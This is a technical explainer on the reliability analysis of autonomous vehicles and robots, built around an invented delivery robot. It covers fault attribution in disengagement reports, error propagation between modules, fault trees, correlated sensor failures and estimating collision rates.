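One of the invented robot's possible failures is that the planner never sends a brake command. Suppose the requirement allows at most one such failure in 1,000 encounters, the developers aimed for one in 10,000, and the engineers were initially 80 per cent confident that the planner met that target. They are also 95 per cent confident that the update did no harm.

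| Failure-free encounters with the new version | Confidence without old evidence | Confidence with unlimited old evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 98.4% | 99.6% |

The old evidence helps most just after the update, and its advantage shrinks as the new version gains experience of its own.

The result depends on φ, so the engineers need to justify the 95 per cent. The case is strongest if the update only adds something, such as an independent monitor that can also apply the brakes. The new system then fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too, unless the monitor causes failures of its own. A fault tree analysis can support such a claim. Retraining a network offers no such guarantee because the new version can miss obstacles that the old one detected. Salako and colleagues suggest estimating the remaining doubt from how often similar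 changes have reduced reliability. If 19 of the last 20 updates did no harm, a flat prior gives φ = 20/22, or 91 per cent.

The results can be very different if the engineers hold the seemingly similar belief that systems built by the new process are usually, but not always, safer than systems built by the old one. In an example that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues discuss, successes with the old system raise confidence in the new one up to about 500 million demands, but further successes lower it. Such a long record suggests that the old system was exceptionally good, so the new one may well be less safe, as an exception to the usual pattern.

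Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the same approach when the software stays the same but the conditions get easier. In their example, the share of adverse scenarios drops from 14 to 9 per cent when a car moves from winter to summer driving. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse. About 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then replace roughly 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario counts for about an eighth of a summer one. The benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates. The drop in adverse scenarios prompted the 90 per cent figure, but they chose it by judgement rather than calculating it. They leave software updates to future work. The method would not help the robot on its move to the coast, where conditions get harder.

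These calculations assume that no failures have occurred, so they suit rare, severe failure modes. Common modes are easier to measure again. If the camera's miss probability stayed at 2 per cent, 1,000 encounters with the new version would produce about 20 misses. The engineers could get a first estimate sooner by running the new detector on old recordings in which people have already labelled the obstacles. Unlike the old counts, which lose much of their value after an update, the recordings remain useful as long as the sensors stay the same. Replaying them cannot show how the robot would have moved after a different detection, so the planner still needs new trials.

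*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a gradual roll-out for systems whose failures are too rare to measure before release. A new system starts operating on a small scale to limit harm, and safe operation at each stage supports a larger scale at the next. The robot's engineers could install an update on a few robots first and extend it to the rest as evidence accumulates. They would need to count failures and encounters separately for each release, and a new update partway through the roll-out would restart much of the count.

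## Deciding which component caused a failure

An FMEA counts each failure under a particular component, so someone has to decide which component failed. Engineers call this attribution. It is easy when a cable breaks, but much harder when a log shows only that a vehicle braked late. If a pedestrian steps in front of the invented delivery robot and the robot stops too late, its engineers have at least five explanations to check:

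| Possible source | What the recording would show |
|---|---|
| Detection | the pedestrian is visible, but the detectors report them late or not at all |
| Prediction | the detectors report the pedestrian in time, but the software expects them to stand still |
| Planning | the prediction is right, but the brake command comes late |
| Human supervisor | a person takes control and then brakes too late |
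| Another road user | the pedestrian steps out too close for any robot to stop |

More than one component can contribute to a failure. If the detectors and the planner are each slightly slow, their combined delay may cause a failure even though neither crosses its own cut-off. The failure record table would then show a failure with no cause.

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha et al., 2018) describes a collision with several plausible causes. A Waymo prototype in Mountain View, California, decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution and could do little except brake, and a car that was changing lanes behind the prototype hit it. Waymo logged the cause of the takeover as either a reckless road user or an incorrect prediction of behaviour. The driver behind was legally at fault. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the collision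 to the prototype's perception system, which they think did not interpret the changing scene in time.

### What a human takeover measures

Public test records mostly consist of disengagements, many of which begin with a driver's judgement about what the car will do next. Banerjee and colleagues treat disengagements started by the driver as cautionary and those started by the car as signs of a design limit. In their data, the car started 48 per cent of disengagements on average. Zhang, Yang and Zhou found that test drivers started 80 per cent of those in later Californian reports, up to 2020, because they felt uncomfortable with a manoeuvre or did not trust the car enough (summarised in Ward, 2024, *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*).

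A takeover can therefore happen without a failure. Takeover records can also miss failures, and Pan and colleagues warn that disengagement counts leave out hazardous behaviour that nobody interrupts. In 264 of the invented robot's encounters, one sensor missed the obstacle but the robot still stopped, so a supervisor walking beside it would have had no reason to step in.

Companies also seem to differ in what they count. In the 2018 study, Waymo had one accident for every 18 disengagements, while the car-parts maker Delphi had one for 572. At Waymo's ratio, Delphi would have had about 31 accidents instead of one, so chance doesn't plausibly explain the difference. A typical Delphi disengagement was probably less dangerous, or its drivers took over earlier.

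The driver can also be part of the cause. Test drivers took 0.85 seconds on average to assume control after the car alerted them. That average excludes the time it took to detect the problem, which mattered in the Mountain View collision. Some entries are doubtful, such as Volkswagen's report of a reaction time of nearly four hours, which Banerjee and colleagues suspect is a mistake.

### The 2018 study of 5,328 disengagements

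Banerjee and colleagues collected the reports that 12 companies filed in California for September 2014 to November 2016. The companies' 144 cars drove 1,116,605 autonomous miles and had 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. The reports were scanned documents in different formats, so the researchers converted them to text with character-recognition software, typed in what the software could not read, and put the results into a common format.

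They then went through the descriptions several times to build a "failure dictionary", a list of phrases that indicate particular faults. A program compared each description with the dictionary and assigned the fault tag that shared the most keywords with it. If no tag matched, the program marked the cause as unknown.

The researchers needed a model of the car to group the tags by component, but the companies had not disclosed their designs. The researchers therefore built a generic model from technical documents, using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). This method describes a system as control loops, in which controllers issue commands and receive feedback, and looks for places where control could become inadequate. In the model, sensors feed a recognition system, which feeds a planner and controller that directs the steering and brakes. The test driver and other drivers belong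 to the outer loops.

Four of their examples show how they turned descriptions into categories:

| Company | Reported event | Tag | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | a software module froze | software | computing system |
| Nissan | the car did not see the vehicle ahead | recognition system | machine learning or design |
| Volkswagen | a watchdog, which checks that programs are running, raised an error | computer system | computing system |
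| Waymo | a road user behaved recklessly | environment | machine learning or design |

Banerjee and colleagues concluded that machine learning was the primary cause of 64 per cent of all disengagements. Perception accounted for about 44 per cent and planning and control for about 20 per cent. Hardware and software problems in the computing system caused most of the rest.

### What the 64 per cent rests on

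The published breakdown by cause covers only five companies. One of them is Tesla, which Banerjee and colleagues set aside because 98 per cent of its disengagements had no known cause. Multiplying the other four companies' percentages by their numbers of disengagements reproduces the headline figure:

| Company | Disengagements | Attributed to machine learning or design | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
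| Delphi | 572 | 88% | 502 |
| Waymo | 464 | 64% | 295 |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 3% | 8 |
| Nissan | 135 | 86% | 116 |
| Together | 1,431 | 64% | 921 |

The 64 per cent is therefore a share of 1,431 disengagements, about a quarter of the 5,328. The breakdown leaves out Bosch (2,067 disengagements), Mercedes-Benz (1,360) and GM Cruise (284). Bosch and GM Cruise listed all of theirs as planned tests. The share for all 5,328 could be anywhere from 17 to 90 per cent, depending on what caused the other 3,897.

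The average also combines figures as different as 3 per cent at Volkswagen and 88 per cent at Delphi. Volkswagen reported only disengagements that the car itself had started. A car can detect that a program has frozen, but usually not that it has missed a pedestrian. Volkswagen's reports would therefore contain mostly computing faults even if its perception system were no better than Delphi's.

The results also depend on how failures are categorised. Banerjee and colleagues counted undetected roadworks, cyclists, pedestrians, rain and sun glare as perception problems, because the car has to interpret its surroundings. This is reasonable for a cyclist the car did not see, but less convincing for Waymo's disengagements involving reckless road users, since a test driver may want to take over even when the car has perceived a reckless driver correctly. They attributed 248 of Waymo's disengagements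 to perception. If half of these were due to other people's driving, the overall share attributed to machine learning would fall from 64 to 56 per cent. The same category includes "design bug", for situations that the car was not designed to handle, although such a gap need not involve a learned component.

The researchers checked their dictionary by hand, but without the companies' internal data they could not compare its labels with engineers' findings. They also write that Waymo reported more computing faults than machine-learning problems, but their table gives 36 per cent for computing and 64 per cent for machine learning. The study is good evidence that test drivers and companies often described problems with perception and planning, but it does not establish how often learned components failed.

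### Clustering the 2023 reports

Ward used an algorithm to group disengagement reports instead of defining the groups in advance. The 6,584 reports that 21 companies filed for 2023 contained only 312 different descriptions, because each company mostly reused its own templates. Ward applied a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, and described each text by its mix of ten topics. A clustering algorithm then sorted the texts into eight groups, the number that separated them best, and Ward named each group based on its most common words.

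One group, "safety protocol deviations", contained 3,566 reports, or 54 per cent of all disengagements for the year. Because this label was broad, Ward divided the group by hand and attributed 1,926 of its reports, or 29 per cent of all disengagements, to incorrect predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan.

The templates limit what these groups can reveal. In the cluster that Ward named "complex navigation difficulties", the words "pedal", "pressed" and "velocity" each occur 76 times. These words describe how the driver took over, not why, so the algorithm may have grouped reports by a company's phrasing as much as by cause. One description gives the cause as "object, lane detection or other issue", which an algorithm could not assign to a single component. Ward also cites Anderberg and Olsson, who tried to turn reports up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios and found that many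 contained too little information to reconstruct the event.

Ward concludes that an incorrect prediction greatly raises the odds of a bad motion plan. The reports cannot support this, because they leave out the incorrect predictions that did no harm. The change from perception in the 2018 study to prediction in 2023 also does not show that the cars' perception has improved, because the companies, their templates and the categories were all different.

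### Errors that spread between modules

Even a precise description usually identifies only the module where someone noticed the problem, and the error may have begun earlier. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish primary errors, which a module makes despite good input, from propagated errors, which bad input triggers. A log does not record which kind an error is, and an upstream error does not always cause one downstream.

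Their model builds on a triggering point process that the same group published in 2024. In such a process, each upstream error temporarily raises the rate of errors in the next module. With one upstream module, a version that they used for testing is

λ(t) = λ⁰ + Σ αβ × exp(−β × (t − tⱼ))

Here λ⁰ is the module's own error rate, and the sum covers every upstream error at a time tⱼ before t. The constant α is the average number of downstream errors that one upstream error triggers, and β determines how quickly the effect fades. If there are several upstream modules, the formula has a separate sum for each.

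In one numerical test, two detection modules each produce 0.2 errors per unit of time and feed a module that locates objects. The locating module's own error rate is 0.5, and α and β are both 0.3. Its total long-run rate is therefore 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. A model that treats the modules as independent would attribute all 0.62 to the locating module, although 19 per cent of its errors came from the detectors.

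The constants are unknown in practice, so an algorithm must estimate them together with the missing labels. It starts with guessed values for the constants and calculates the probability that each error is primary, which is λ⁰ / λ(t) at the moment of the error. Suppose the only previous detection error occurred one unit of time before the locating error. The detection error adds 0.3 × 0.3 × exp(−0.3), or about 0.07, to the rate. The locating error is therefore primary with probability 0.5 / 0.57, or 88 per cent, and propagated with probability 12 per cent. The algorithm uses these probabilities to update the constants and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

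The calculation compares each error with every earlier upstream error, so it becomes slow for long logs. Pan, Zhang and colleagues speed it up by cutting the log into windows and ignoring links between them. In their tests, windows of 50 time units were about as accurate as the full calculation. Windows of 10 units raised the estimate of the module's own rate to 0.53 and lowered α to 0.25, because the method counted some propagated errors as primary.

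They also tested the model in a driving simulator, injecting errors into chosen modules by adding noise to camera images or removing lidar points. They based the error probabilities on published results for snow, rain and fog. Each run lasted 200 seconds, and the model used the first 180 to predict the number of errors in the last 20. The model did about as well as standard models that treat each module separately when errors continued throughout the run, and much better when they came in bursts. This is plausible because the last 20 seconds fell within a burst, whereas a constant-rate model averages over bursts and quiet periods. Pan and colleagues also report, in a review of reliability methods, that independent models did worse in the 2024 simulations.

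The simulator tests scored predicted counts, so a good result does not show that the model traced each error to the right module. The model assumes that a module's own error rate is constant and that errors spread only from the stage just before it. Fog could violate the first assumption by making both the detectors and the locating module worse. Errors in the two would then cluster in time, and the model could attribute them to propagation instead of fog.

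### Learning causes from drone telemetry

The propagation model takes the direction of influence from the system's design, in which, for example, detectors feed the module that locates objects. Causal discovery tries to learn the direction from data instead. Rawal (2026), in *Causal Learning for Fault and Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, applied the PC algorithm to telemetry from a small aeroplane whose engine failed in flight. This standard method first links every pair of variables, then removes a link if its two variables are independent when others are held fixed. It then uses the pattern of independence to work out the direction of some of the remaining links.

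In the resulting graph, a chain of arrows runs from throttle through thrust, airspeed, lift and altitude to engine failure. Another arrow runs from a measure of roll and yaw stability to engine failure. Rawal interprets the graph as showing how loss of lift or stability can lead to engine failure.

The engine stopped because someone sent a command from the ground to switch it off, and the graph does not include that command. Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) recorded the flights for *ALFA* and modified the autopilot to accept the command. Any resulting loss of speed and height was an effect of the failure, so the arrow from altitude to engine failure points the wrong way.

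Several features of the data could have contributed to this. The log records engine failure about five times a second, so the first record can come up to 0.2 seconds late. Airspeed is measured at least 20 times a second, so four or more readings could show the effects of the failure before the log registers it. Rawal also calculated "thrust" from the throttle setting and the commanded airspeed, neither of which has to fall when the engine stops. The formula for "lift" contains airspeed, so the two are necessarily related.

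Rawal acknowledges that the analysis covers a single flight, that hidden factors may distort it, and that different graphs can fit the same data. *TGTV* (2026), which presents an anomaly detector for drones, uses 46 labelled flights from the same collection, 36 of them with faults. Analysing more of these flights would make the graph less likely to include links that arose by chance, but it would not correct a late timestamp or supply the missing command. In the invented robot's graph, engineers could rule out some wrong arrows in advance, since a collision cannot cause the camera miss that came before it.

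### Actual causes in a fault tree

A graph of general influences does not identify what caused a particular collision. The theory of actual causality, developed by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, addresses individual cases. In July 2026, Caltais and colleagues worked out what its three main definitions mean for fault trees.

Suppose that in a later trial the example robot's planner reacts late (P) and its camera misses the obstacle (C), but its lidar detects it. The robot does not stop, and the engineers want to know which of the two events caused the failure. They might use the design-time tree, P OR (C AND L), or the logically equivalent rearranged tree, (P OR C) AND (P OR L).

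| Definition | When an event is a cause | Design-time tree | Rearranged tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | every event on some path from it to the top event occurred | P | P and C |
| Updated | as above, and the top event would still occur without the other inputs to the OR gates on that path | P | P |
| Modified | it belongs to a smallest set of events without which the top event would not have occurred | P | P |

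The first two rules have an exception for paths on which an AND gate and an OR gate share an input, but only 10 of the 54 real fault trees the researchers checked have such paths.

In the design-time tree, the camera's path to the top event runs through "both sensors miss the obstacle", which did not happen. The rearranged tree connects the camera to the top event through "the planner is late or the camera misses", which did happen. Caltais and colleagues defend letting a tree's shape affect which components count as causes, because intermediate events can represent real subsystems that fail in ways the tree does not list. This reason applies to trees that engineers draw from a design. But the evolutionary algorithm from 2019 rewrites its result as an AND of ORs, and under the original definition that change of format alone would make the camera a cause. The modified definition is safer for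 learned trees because it depends only on their logic.

A simpler test is to check whether the robot would have stopped if one component had worked. This gives the right answer here but fails when more faults occur than were needed to cause the failure. If the planner is late and both sensors miss the obstacle, repairing any one component would not have helped, so the simple test finds no cause. Under the original and updated definitions, each of the three events is a cause. The modified definition gives two joint causes, {P, C} and {P, L}. These are also the smallest sets of repairs that would have prevented the failure, which is probably what an engineer most wants to know.

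All three definitions assume that the tree is correct and that the status of every basic event is known. If a low battery disabled both sensors but is missing from the tree, none of the definitions can identify it as a cause. The definitions also apply only to static trees, so they do not cover a failure that depends on whether the monitor or the main planner failed first.

### Replaying an incident with one component corrected

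Engineers can test such a conclusion by replaying the recorded sensor data through the robot's software with one component's output corrected. This corresponds to setting one basic event in the tree to "not failed". For the incident above, they would first replace the camera's output with a detection labelled by a person. If the brake command still comes too late, correcting the camera alone was not enough. They would then restore the camera's original output and replace the late command with one issued on time. If the robot would have stopped, the planner was a cause.

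The engineers should first replay the failure without correcting anything. A planner that ran late because its computer was overloaded may run on time on a faster office machine, and the failure would then disappear whatever they corrected.

Analysts also have to decide how good the corrected output should be. A person reviewing the video might mark the obstacle a second before a properly working detector would report it. That extra second could give even a slow planner enough time to respond, and the detector would wrongly look like the cause. The corrected output should therefore match what the specification requires of the detector.

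Correcting one component at a time misses failures with too many causes for a single correction to prevent, so the engineers should also try correcting combinations of components. Three components have seven possible combinations, including single components, and ten have 1,023. Correcting one component can also make another work properly. If false camera detections had overloaded the planner, correcting the camera would let the planner finish on time, which suggests that its lateness was a propagated error.

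As in any replay, the recording is valid only up to the point where the corrected robot would have moved differently. After that point, the engineers need a simulator.

In error injection, as in the simulations by Pan, Zhang and colleagues, engineers add one error to a run that went well to see whether it is sufficient to cause a failure under the conditions of that run. Correcting an error in a failed run instead shows whether the error was necessary for that failure.

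### How a changed label moves the FMEA

Some causes remain uncertain after this work. Suppose the robot's engineers review the five failures they had attributed to a late planner in their original log. In three of them, both detectors reported the obstacle within a few milliseconds of their cut-off, and the clocks are not accurate enough to show whether the detectors or the planner was late. If the engineers relabel these three failures, each becomes a miss by both sensors.

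The engineers could also use fractional attribution, which divides each failure among its possible causes according to their probabilities. The algorithm for propagated errors does this when it counts an error as 88 per cent primary and adds up such fractions to estimate a module's own error rate. If the engineers judge the planner responsible with probabilities of 70, 50 and 30 per cent in the three disputed cases, those cases add 1.5 planner failures to the two that nobody disputes.

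| Per 10,000 encounters (invented) | Original labels | Three cases relabelled | Fractional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner reacts late | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Camera misses | 200 | 203 | 201.5 |
| Lidar misses | 100 | 103 | 101.5 |
| Both sensors miss | 18 | 21 | 19.5 |
| Planner's share of the 23 failures | 22% | 9% | 15% |
| Level in the US military standard | A | C | B |

When the engineers relabel the three cases, the robot still fails 23 times and the camera's failure frequency changes by less than 2 per cent, but the planner's falls by more than half. Attribution errors matter most for components that seldom fail, and the planner is the robot's only single point of failure.

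Changing a label can also change the fault tree. If the engineers had relabelled only the camera in these cases, an algorithm that reads minimal cut sets from the table would list the camera as a single point of failure.

The fractional figure of 3.5 is a reasonable estimate for ranking failure modes, but it is less certain than it looks because all three disputed cases depend on the same clocks. If the clocks are wrong in one direction, all three failures probably belong to the planner, which brings its count to five. If they are wrong in the other direction, all three belong to the detectors and the planner's count is two. To allow for both this doubt and chance, the engineers could combine the lower 95 per cent limit for two failures with the upper limit for five, which gives a range of 0.24 to 11.7 late reactions per 10,000 encounters. The planner's occurrence rating, on their scale from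 1 to 10, could then be anything from 2 to 6, instead of 4 to 6 with the original labels.

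## Calculating system risk from learned frequencies

Once engineers have a frequency for each basic event, they can use the fault tree to calculate how often the whole system fails. For the invented robot, they could count the failures instead. It failed to stop 23 times in 10,000 encounters, with a 95 per cent interval of 15 to 35 per 10,000. But redundancy is meant to make system failures rare, and it can make them too rare to count. The calculation then relies on the tree's structure in place of the missing data, so any error in the structure carries over into the result.

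### Three sensors and a vote

An example from Werling and colleagues shows how much data this can save. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. A single sensor therefore can't prevent braking by missing a pedestrian or trigger it with a false detection. The minimal cut sets for failing to brake are the three pairs of sensors.

In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, so the flat prior gives miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the vote fails with probability

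p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The last term is a correction for encounters in which all three sensors miss, because the other terms count these three times.

To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, engineers would need 1 / (n + 2) to equal 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. That takes about 91,000 stops without a failure, which Werling and colleagues round to 100,000. Testing the sensors separately takes about a hundredth as much data.

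The estimate of 1.1 in 100,000 is still very uncertain. Each sensor's miss probability has its own distribution, and combining the three distributions gives a standard deviation of about 1.0 in 100,000, almost as large as the estimate.

Multiplying the three estimates gives the right average only because engineers estimate each sensor's probability separately. If two sensors were copies of one model, engineers might estimate a single probability p for both. After 1,000 encounters without a miss, their estimate of p would be about 1 in 1,000, and squaring that estimate would give 1 in a million for a joint miss. The correct average of p² is 2 in a million, because if p is higher than expected, it is higher for both sensors.

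### What independence hides

The same calculation badly underestimates the invented robot's failures. Assuming independence, it predicts only 2 joint misses in 10,000 encounters. Adding the planner's 5 late reactions gives 7 failures, but the robot failed 23 times. If the true average were 7, only about one log in 700,000 would contain 23 or more failures.

The intervals around the sensor frequencies do not account for this error. Even multiplying the upper limits for both sensors gives an estimate of only 2.8 joint misses, compared with the 18 in the log. More data would narrow the intervals without correcting the estimate.

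Since fog accounts for the link between the two sensors' misses, calculating separately for each type of weather fixes the problem.

| Per 10,000 encounters (invented) | From overall rates | Split by fog | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors miss, in fog | – | 18.0 | 18 |
| Both sensors miss, no fog | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both sensors miss, total | 2.0 | 18.2 | 18 |
| Planner reacts late | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
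| Robot does not stop | 7.0 | 23.2 | 23 |

The difference between the two predictions depends on how much fog worsens both sensors:

extra joint misses = w(1 − w) × (c₁ − c₀) × (l₁ − l₀)

Here w is the share of encounters in fog, and c and l are the miss probabilities of the camera and lidar, with subscript 1 for fog and 0 for no fog. For the robot, this is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.232 × 0.147, or 16.2 per 10,000. If fog affected only one sensor, one bracket would be zero and the overall rates would give the right answer.

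The match with the log is a real check on the calculation, which uses each sensor's misses but not the number of joint misses. The check is not very precise, because 18 observed joint misses are compatible with a true average of 11 to 28, so a second common cause could still account for several of them.

If the sensors are independent in fog, the tree also makes the estimate more precise. The separate miss rates in fog are estimated from 120 and 75 misses, and multiplying them gives a range of about 14 to 23 joint misses per 10,000 encounters. Counting the joint misses directly gives a wider range of 11 to 28.

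Werling and colleagues recommend this kind of split when engineers can identify a common cause. They also advise keeping a weak influence in the model if it affects several redundant sensors, since it may have a large effect on the system even if it barely affects each sensor. A common cause can also affect parts other than sensors. For example, rain shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances.

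### How little correlation it takes

Developers of self-driving cars have often relied on sensors failing independently. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), Weast argues that two independent sensing channels, each with failure probability p, both fail with probability p². In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua accept that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidars, but they expect the errors to differ, with the camera missing objects and the lidar reporting false ones because of reflections from particles in the air. They regard radar and cameras as a better pair because different conditions impair them, bad weather for cameras and stray metal objects for radar.

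Different sensors can still share software and hardware problems. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that frozen frames and delays can corrupt data before the car combines its sensors. Wear inside a sensor can also interact with outside disturbances and produce errors that look like ordinary clutter, so the car treats them as real.

Very little dependence is enough to spoil the calculation. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show that two components with the same small failure probability p and a correlation ρ between their failures both fail with probability

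p(both) ≈ p² + ρp

When p is small, even a weak correlation makes ρp larger than p². The invented robot's sensors have a correlation of only 0.11, yet they miss together nine times as often as independent sensors would. In the three-sensor vote, a correlation of 0.01 between each pair could raise the failure probability from 1.1 to as much as 6.7 in 100,000.

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that showing directly that a car's perception is far safer than human drivers would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two networks with independent errors would cut this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between their errors would raise it to about 37 billion.

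Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation between the errors of paired neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Networks trained on the same data had error correlations of 0.71 for letters and about 0.73 for photographs. Training them on separate data lowered these to about 0.58 and 0.65, while using a different network design hardly lowered them. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits was more effective, but their errors were still far from independent. These were small academic tasks, and they caution that the results don't apply directly to cameras, lidars and radars.

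Proving that a correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. If the system may fail with probability p_tol, the correlation has to be about as small as √p_tol, and showing this takes roughly z² / p_tol paired observations, where z depends on the required confidence. The hundredfold reduction in data in the voting example therefore depends on a low correlation that its 1,000 encounters cannot confirm. Even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in those encounters, the count alone would only support an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the rate of shared misses. Werling and colleagues instead justify the assumption of low correlation by design, using different types of sensor and training them on separate data.

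### Common-cause parameters

Engineers can allow for shared failures without knowing their cause. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures also affects its partner. Two similar components with failure probability p then fail together with probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The alpha-factor model extends this to larger groups by estimating the share of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook covers both models and the related multiple Greek letter model.

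The robot's camera and lidar have 300 misses between them. Both sensors missed in 18 encounters, which account for 36 of those misses, so β = 36/300, or 12 per cent. Of the 282 encounters with at least one miss, both sensors missed in 18, or 6.4 per cent.

The β of 12 per cent reflects the mix of weather in the trial rather than the sensors themselves. In a town without fog, the camera would miss 84 obstacles per 10,000 and the lidar 26, an average of 55. The beta-factor model would then predict about 7 joint misses per 10,000, while splitting the data by fog gives 0.2. Splitting the data is the better method when the common cause is known and logged.

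The model is more useful for causes that nobody has identified, but then there are usually few joint failures from which to estimate β. Even if none of the three misses in the voting example coincided, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of misses that are joint would be 63 per cent. If two better sensors each missed one obstacle in 1,000, and 5 per cent of each sensor's misses were shared, a joint miss would happen once in 20,000 encounters. Collecting ten joint misses would take 200,000 encounters, more than twice the 91,000 that voting was supposed to save.

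The US nuclear industry deals with this by pooling failure data across plants. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses 15 years of equipment failure reports. Pooling works for pumps and valves because many plants use similar ones for decades. Makers of delivery robots have no such pool, and a β estimated from pumps would be of little use for two neural networks. Werling and colleagues also point out that these parameters are hard to estimate because failures are rare.

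### Histograms instead of single probabilities

*Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), a conference proposal from the autonomous-systems safety company Edge Case Research, drops the single probability for each leaf of the fault tree. The company considers one number adequate for hardware but not for software or machine learning. The proposed method converts each component's log into a histogram of the time between violations, which are moments when a measurement crosses its safety threshold.

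At ten obstacles an hour, the hypothetical robot's camera misses one every five hours on average. It misses one about every 25 minutes in fog and about every 12 hours in clear weather, so the single average describes hardly any period of operation.

The method then uses Monte Carlo sampling. In each run, the program randomly draws a failure probability for every leaf from its histogram and combines the values through the gates. Thousands of runs produce a histogram for the top event and for each intermediate event. Engineers can compare the intermediate histograms with test data long before they have seen enough top events to do the same for the top event. They link each tree to an entry in a list of known hazards and improve the system until the calculated risk is acceptable.

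Sampling must still account for common causes. The program has to draw the weather first and then use the camera and lidar values for that weather. If it draws the camera and lidar values independently, it produces a histogram, but the robot's average is still 7 failures per 10,000 encounters.

Werling and colleagues sample causes before effects. In their example, a vehicle partly blocks the lane ahead. The program draws the speed, the position of the obstacle and the distance at which each sensor detects it, then calculates whether the car brakes in time and how likely an injury is. From 100,000 samples, the probability of an injury at or above a chosen severity is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, plus or minus 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying by 0.02 such situations an hour gives about one such injury per 900,000 hours, roughly ten times the permitted rate. The engineers find from the samples that high speed dominates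 the risk, so they limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. The margin of error covers only the randomness of the sampling, so four times as many samples would halve it but would not make the sensor data more certain.

Because real failures are scarce, Edge Case Research also uses simulated driving, and it needs a way to check the simulator. It compares the real and simulated histograms with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

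D = Σ rᵢ × ln(rᵢ / sᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of real observations in bin i and sᵢ the share of simulated ones. D is 0 if the histograms are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose the engineers had built the robot's simulator without fog:

| Time between camera misses (invented) | Real | Simulated without fog |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 58% | 8% |
| 1 to 10 hours | 25% | 49% |
| Over 10 hours | 17% | 43% |

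The divergence is about 0.82, and nearly all of it comes from the short gaps that the simulator fails to produce. Engineers would investigate the events with the largest divergence first. After release, they could compare the conditions they designed for with those the fleet meets in the same way.

Edge Case Research cautions that the results depend on the quality of the fault trees, which may leave out unknown triggering conditions. It also notes that nobody has established how small the divergence must be to be safe, so a divergence of 0.82 is useful for ranking a problem but not for deciding whether to trust the simulator. It adds that other histograms might work better than the histogram of time between violations.

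### From perception errors to collisions

Most perception errors never cause a crash, because another sensor catches the object or because nothing is close enough to hit. Engineers call this masking. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, from Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye, model the masking that comes from traffic:

collision rate = perception error rate × probability of a situation in which the error matters

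They applied the formula to cars that fail to detect the vehicle ahead on a motorway. They counted a situation as dangerous if that vehicle was braking, or if the car would reach it within five seconds. The shares come from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Dangerous share of that time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
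| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 19.9% |

Only about a fifth of severe misses would therefore lead to a collision. On German motorways, human drivers have about one accident with serious or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours of driving. An autonomous car would match that rate if it made one severe miss about every 26,000 hours.

Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in the other direction, for a lidar detector from academic research. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector made three severe misses that spanned 17 frames. Oboril and colleagues counted each frame as a separate error, which gives 12.1 errors an hour and a collision every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error instead gives a collision every 2.3 hours, and sampling uncertainty alone puts that figure anywhere from 0.8 to 11 hours. They chose the detector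 only to illustrate the method, and they plan to include the duration of errors in future work.

*The missing link* (2021) addresses duration by defining hazards as patterns of errors across frames. For example, if a detector repeatedly puts an oncoming car in the wrong place, the software may misjudge its speed and turn left in front of it. For each set of conditions, a separate formula uses errors in single frames to calculate an upper limit on the probability of the whole pattern. The formulas must differ because errors may be nearly independent under some conditions and come in long runs under others. If a detector missed one frame in ten independently, five misses in a row would have a probability of 1 in 100,000, but a patch of glare could easily cause all five.

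The model by Oboril and colleagues also assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. That assumption failed for the robot's two sensors and is doubtful here for similar reasons. Dense traffic hides vehicles from the sensors and also shortens the gaps between vehicles. In addition, the driving data come from human drivers, and an automated car might keep a longer distance and get into fewer dangerous situations.

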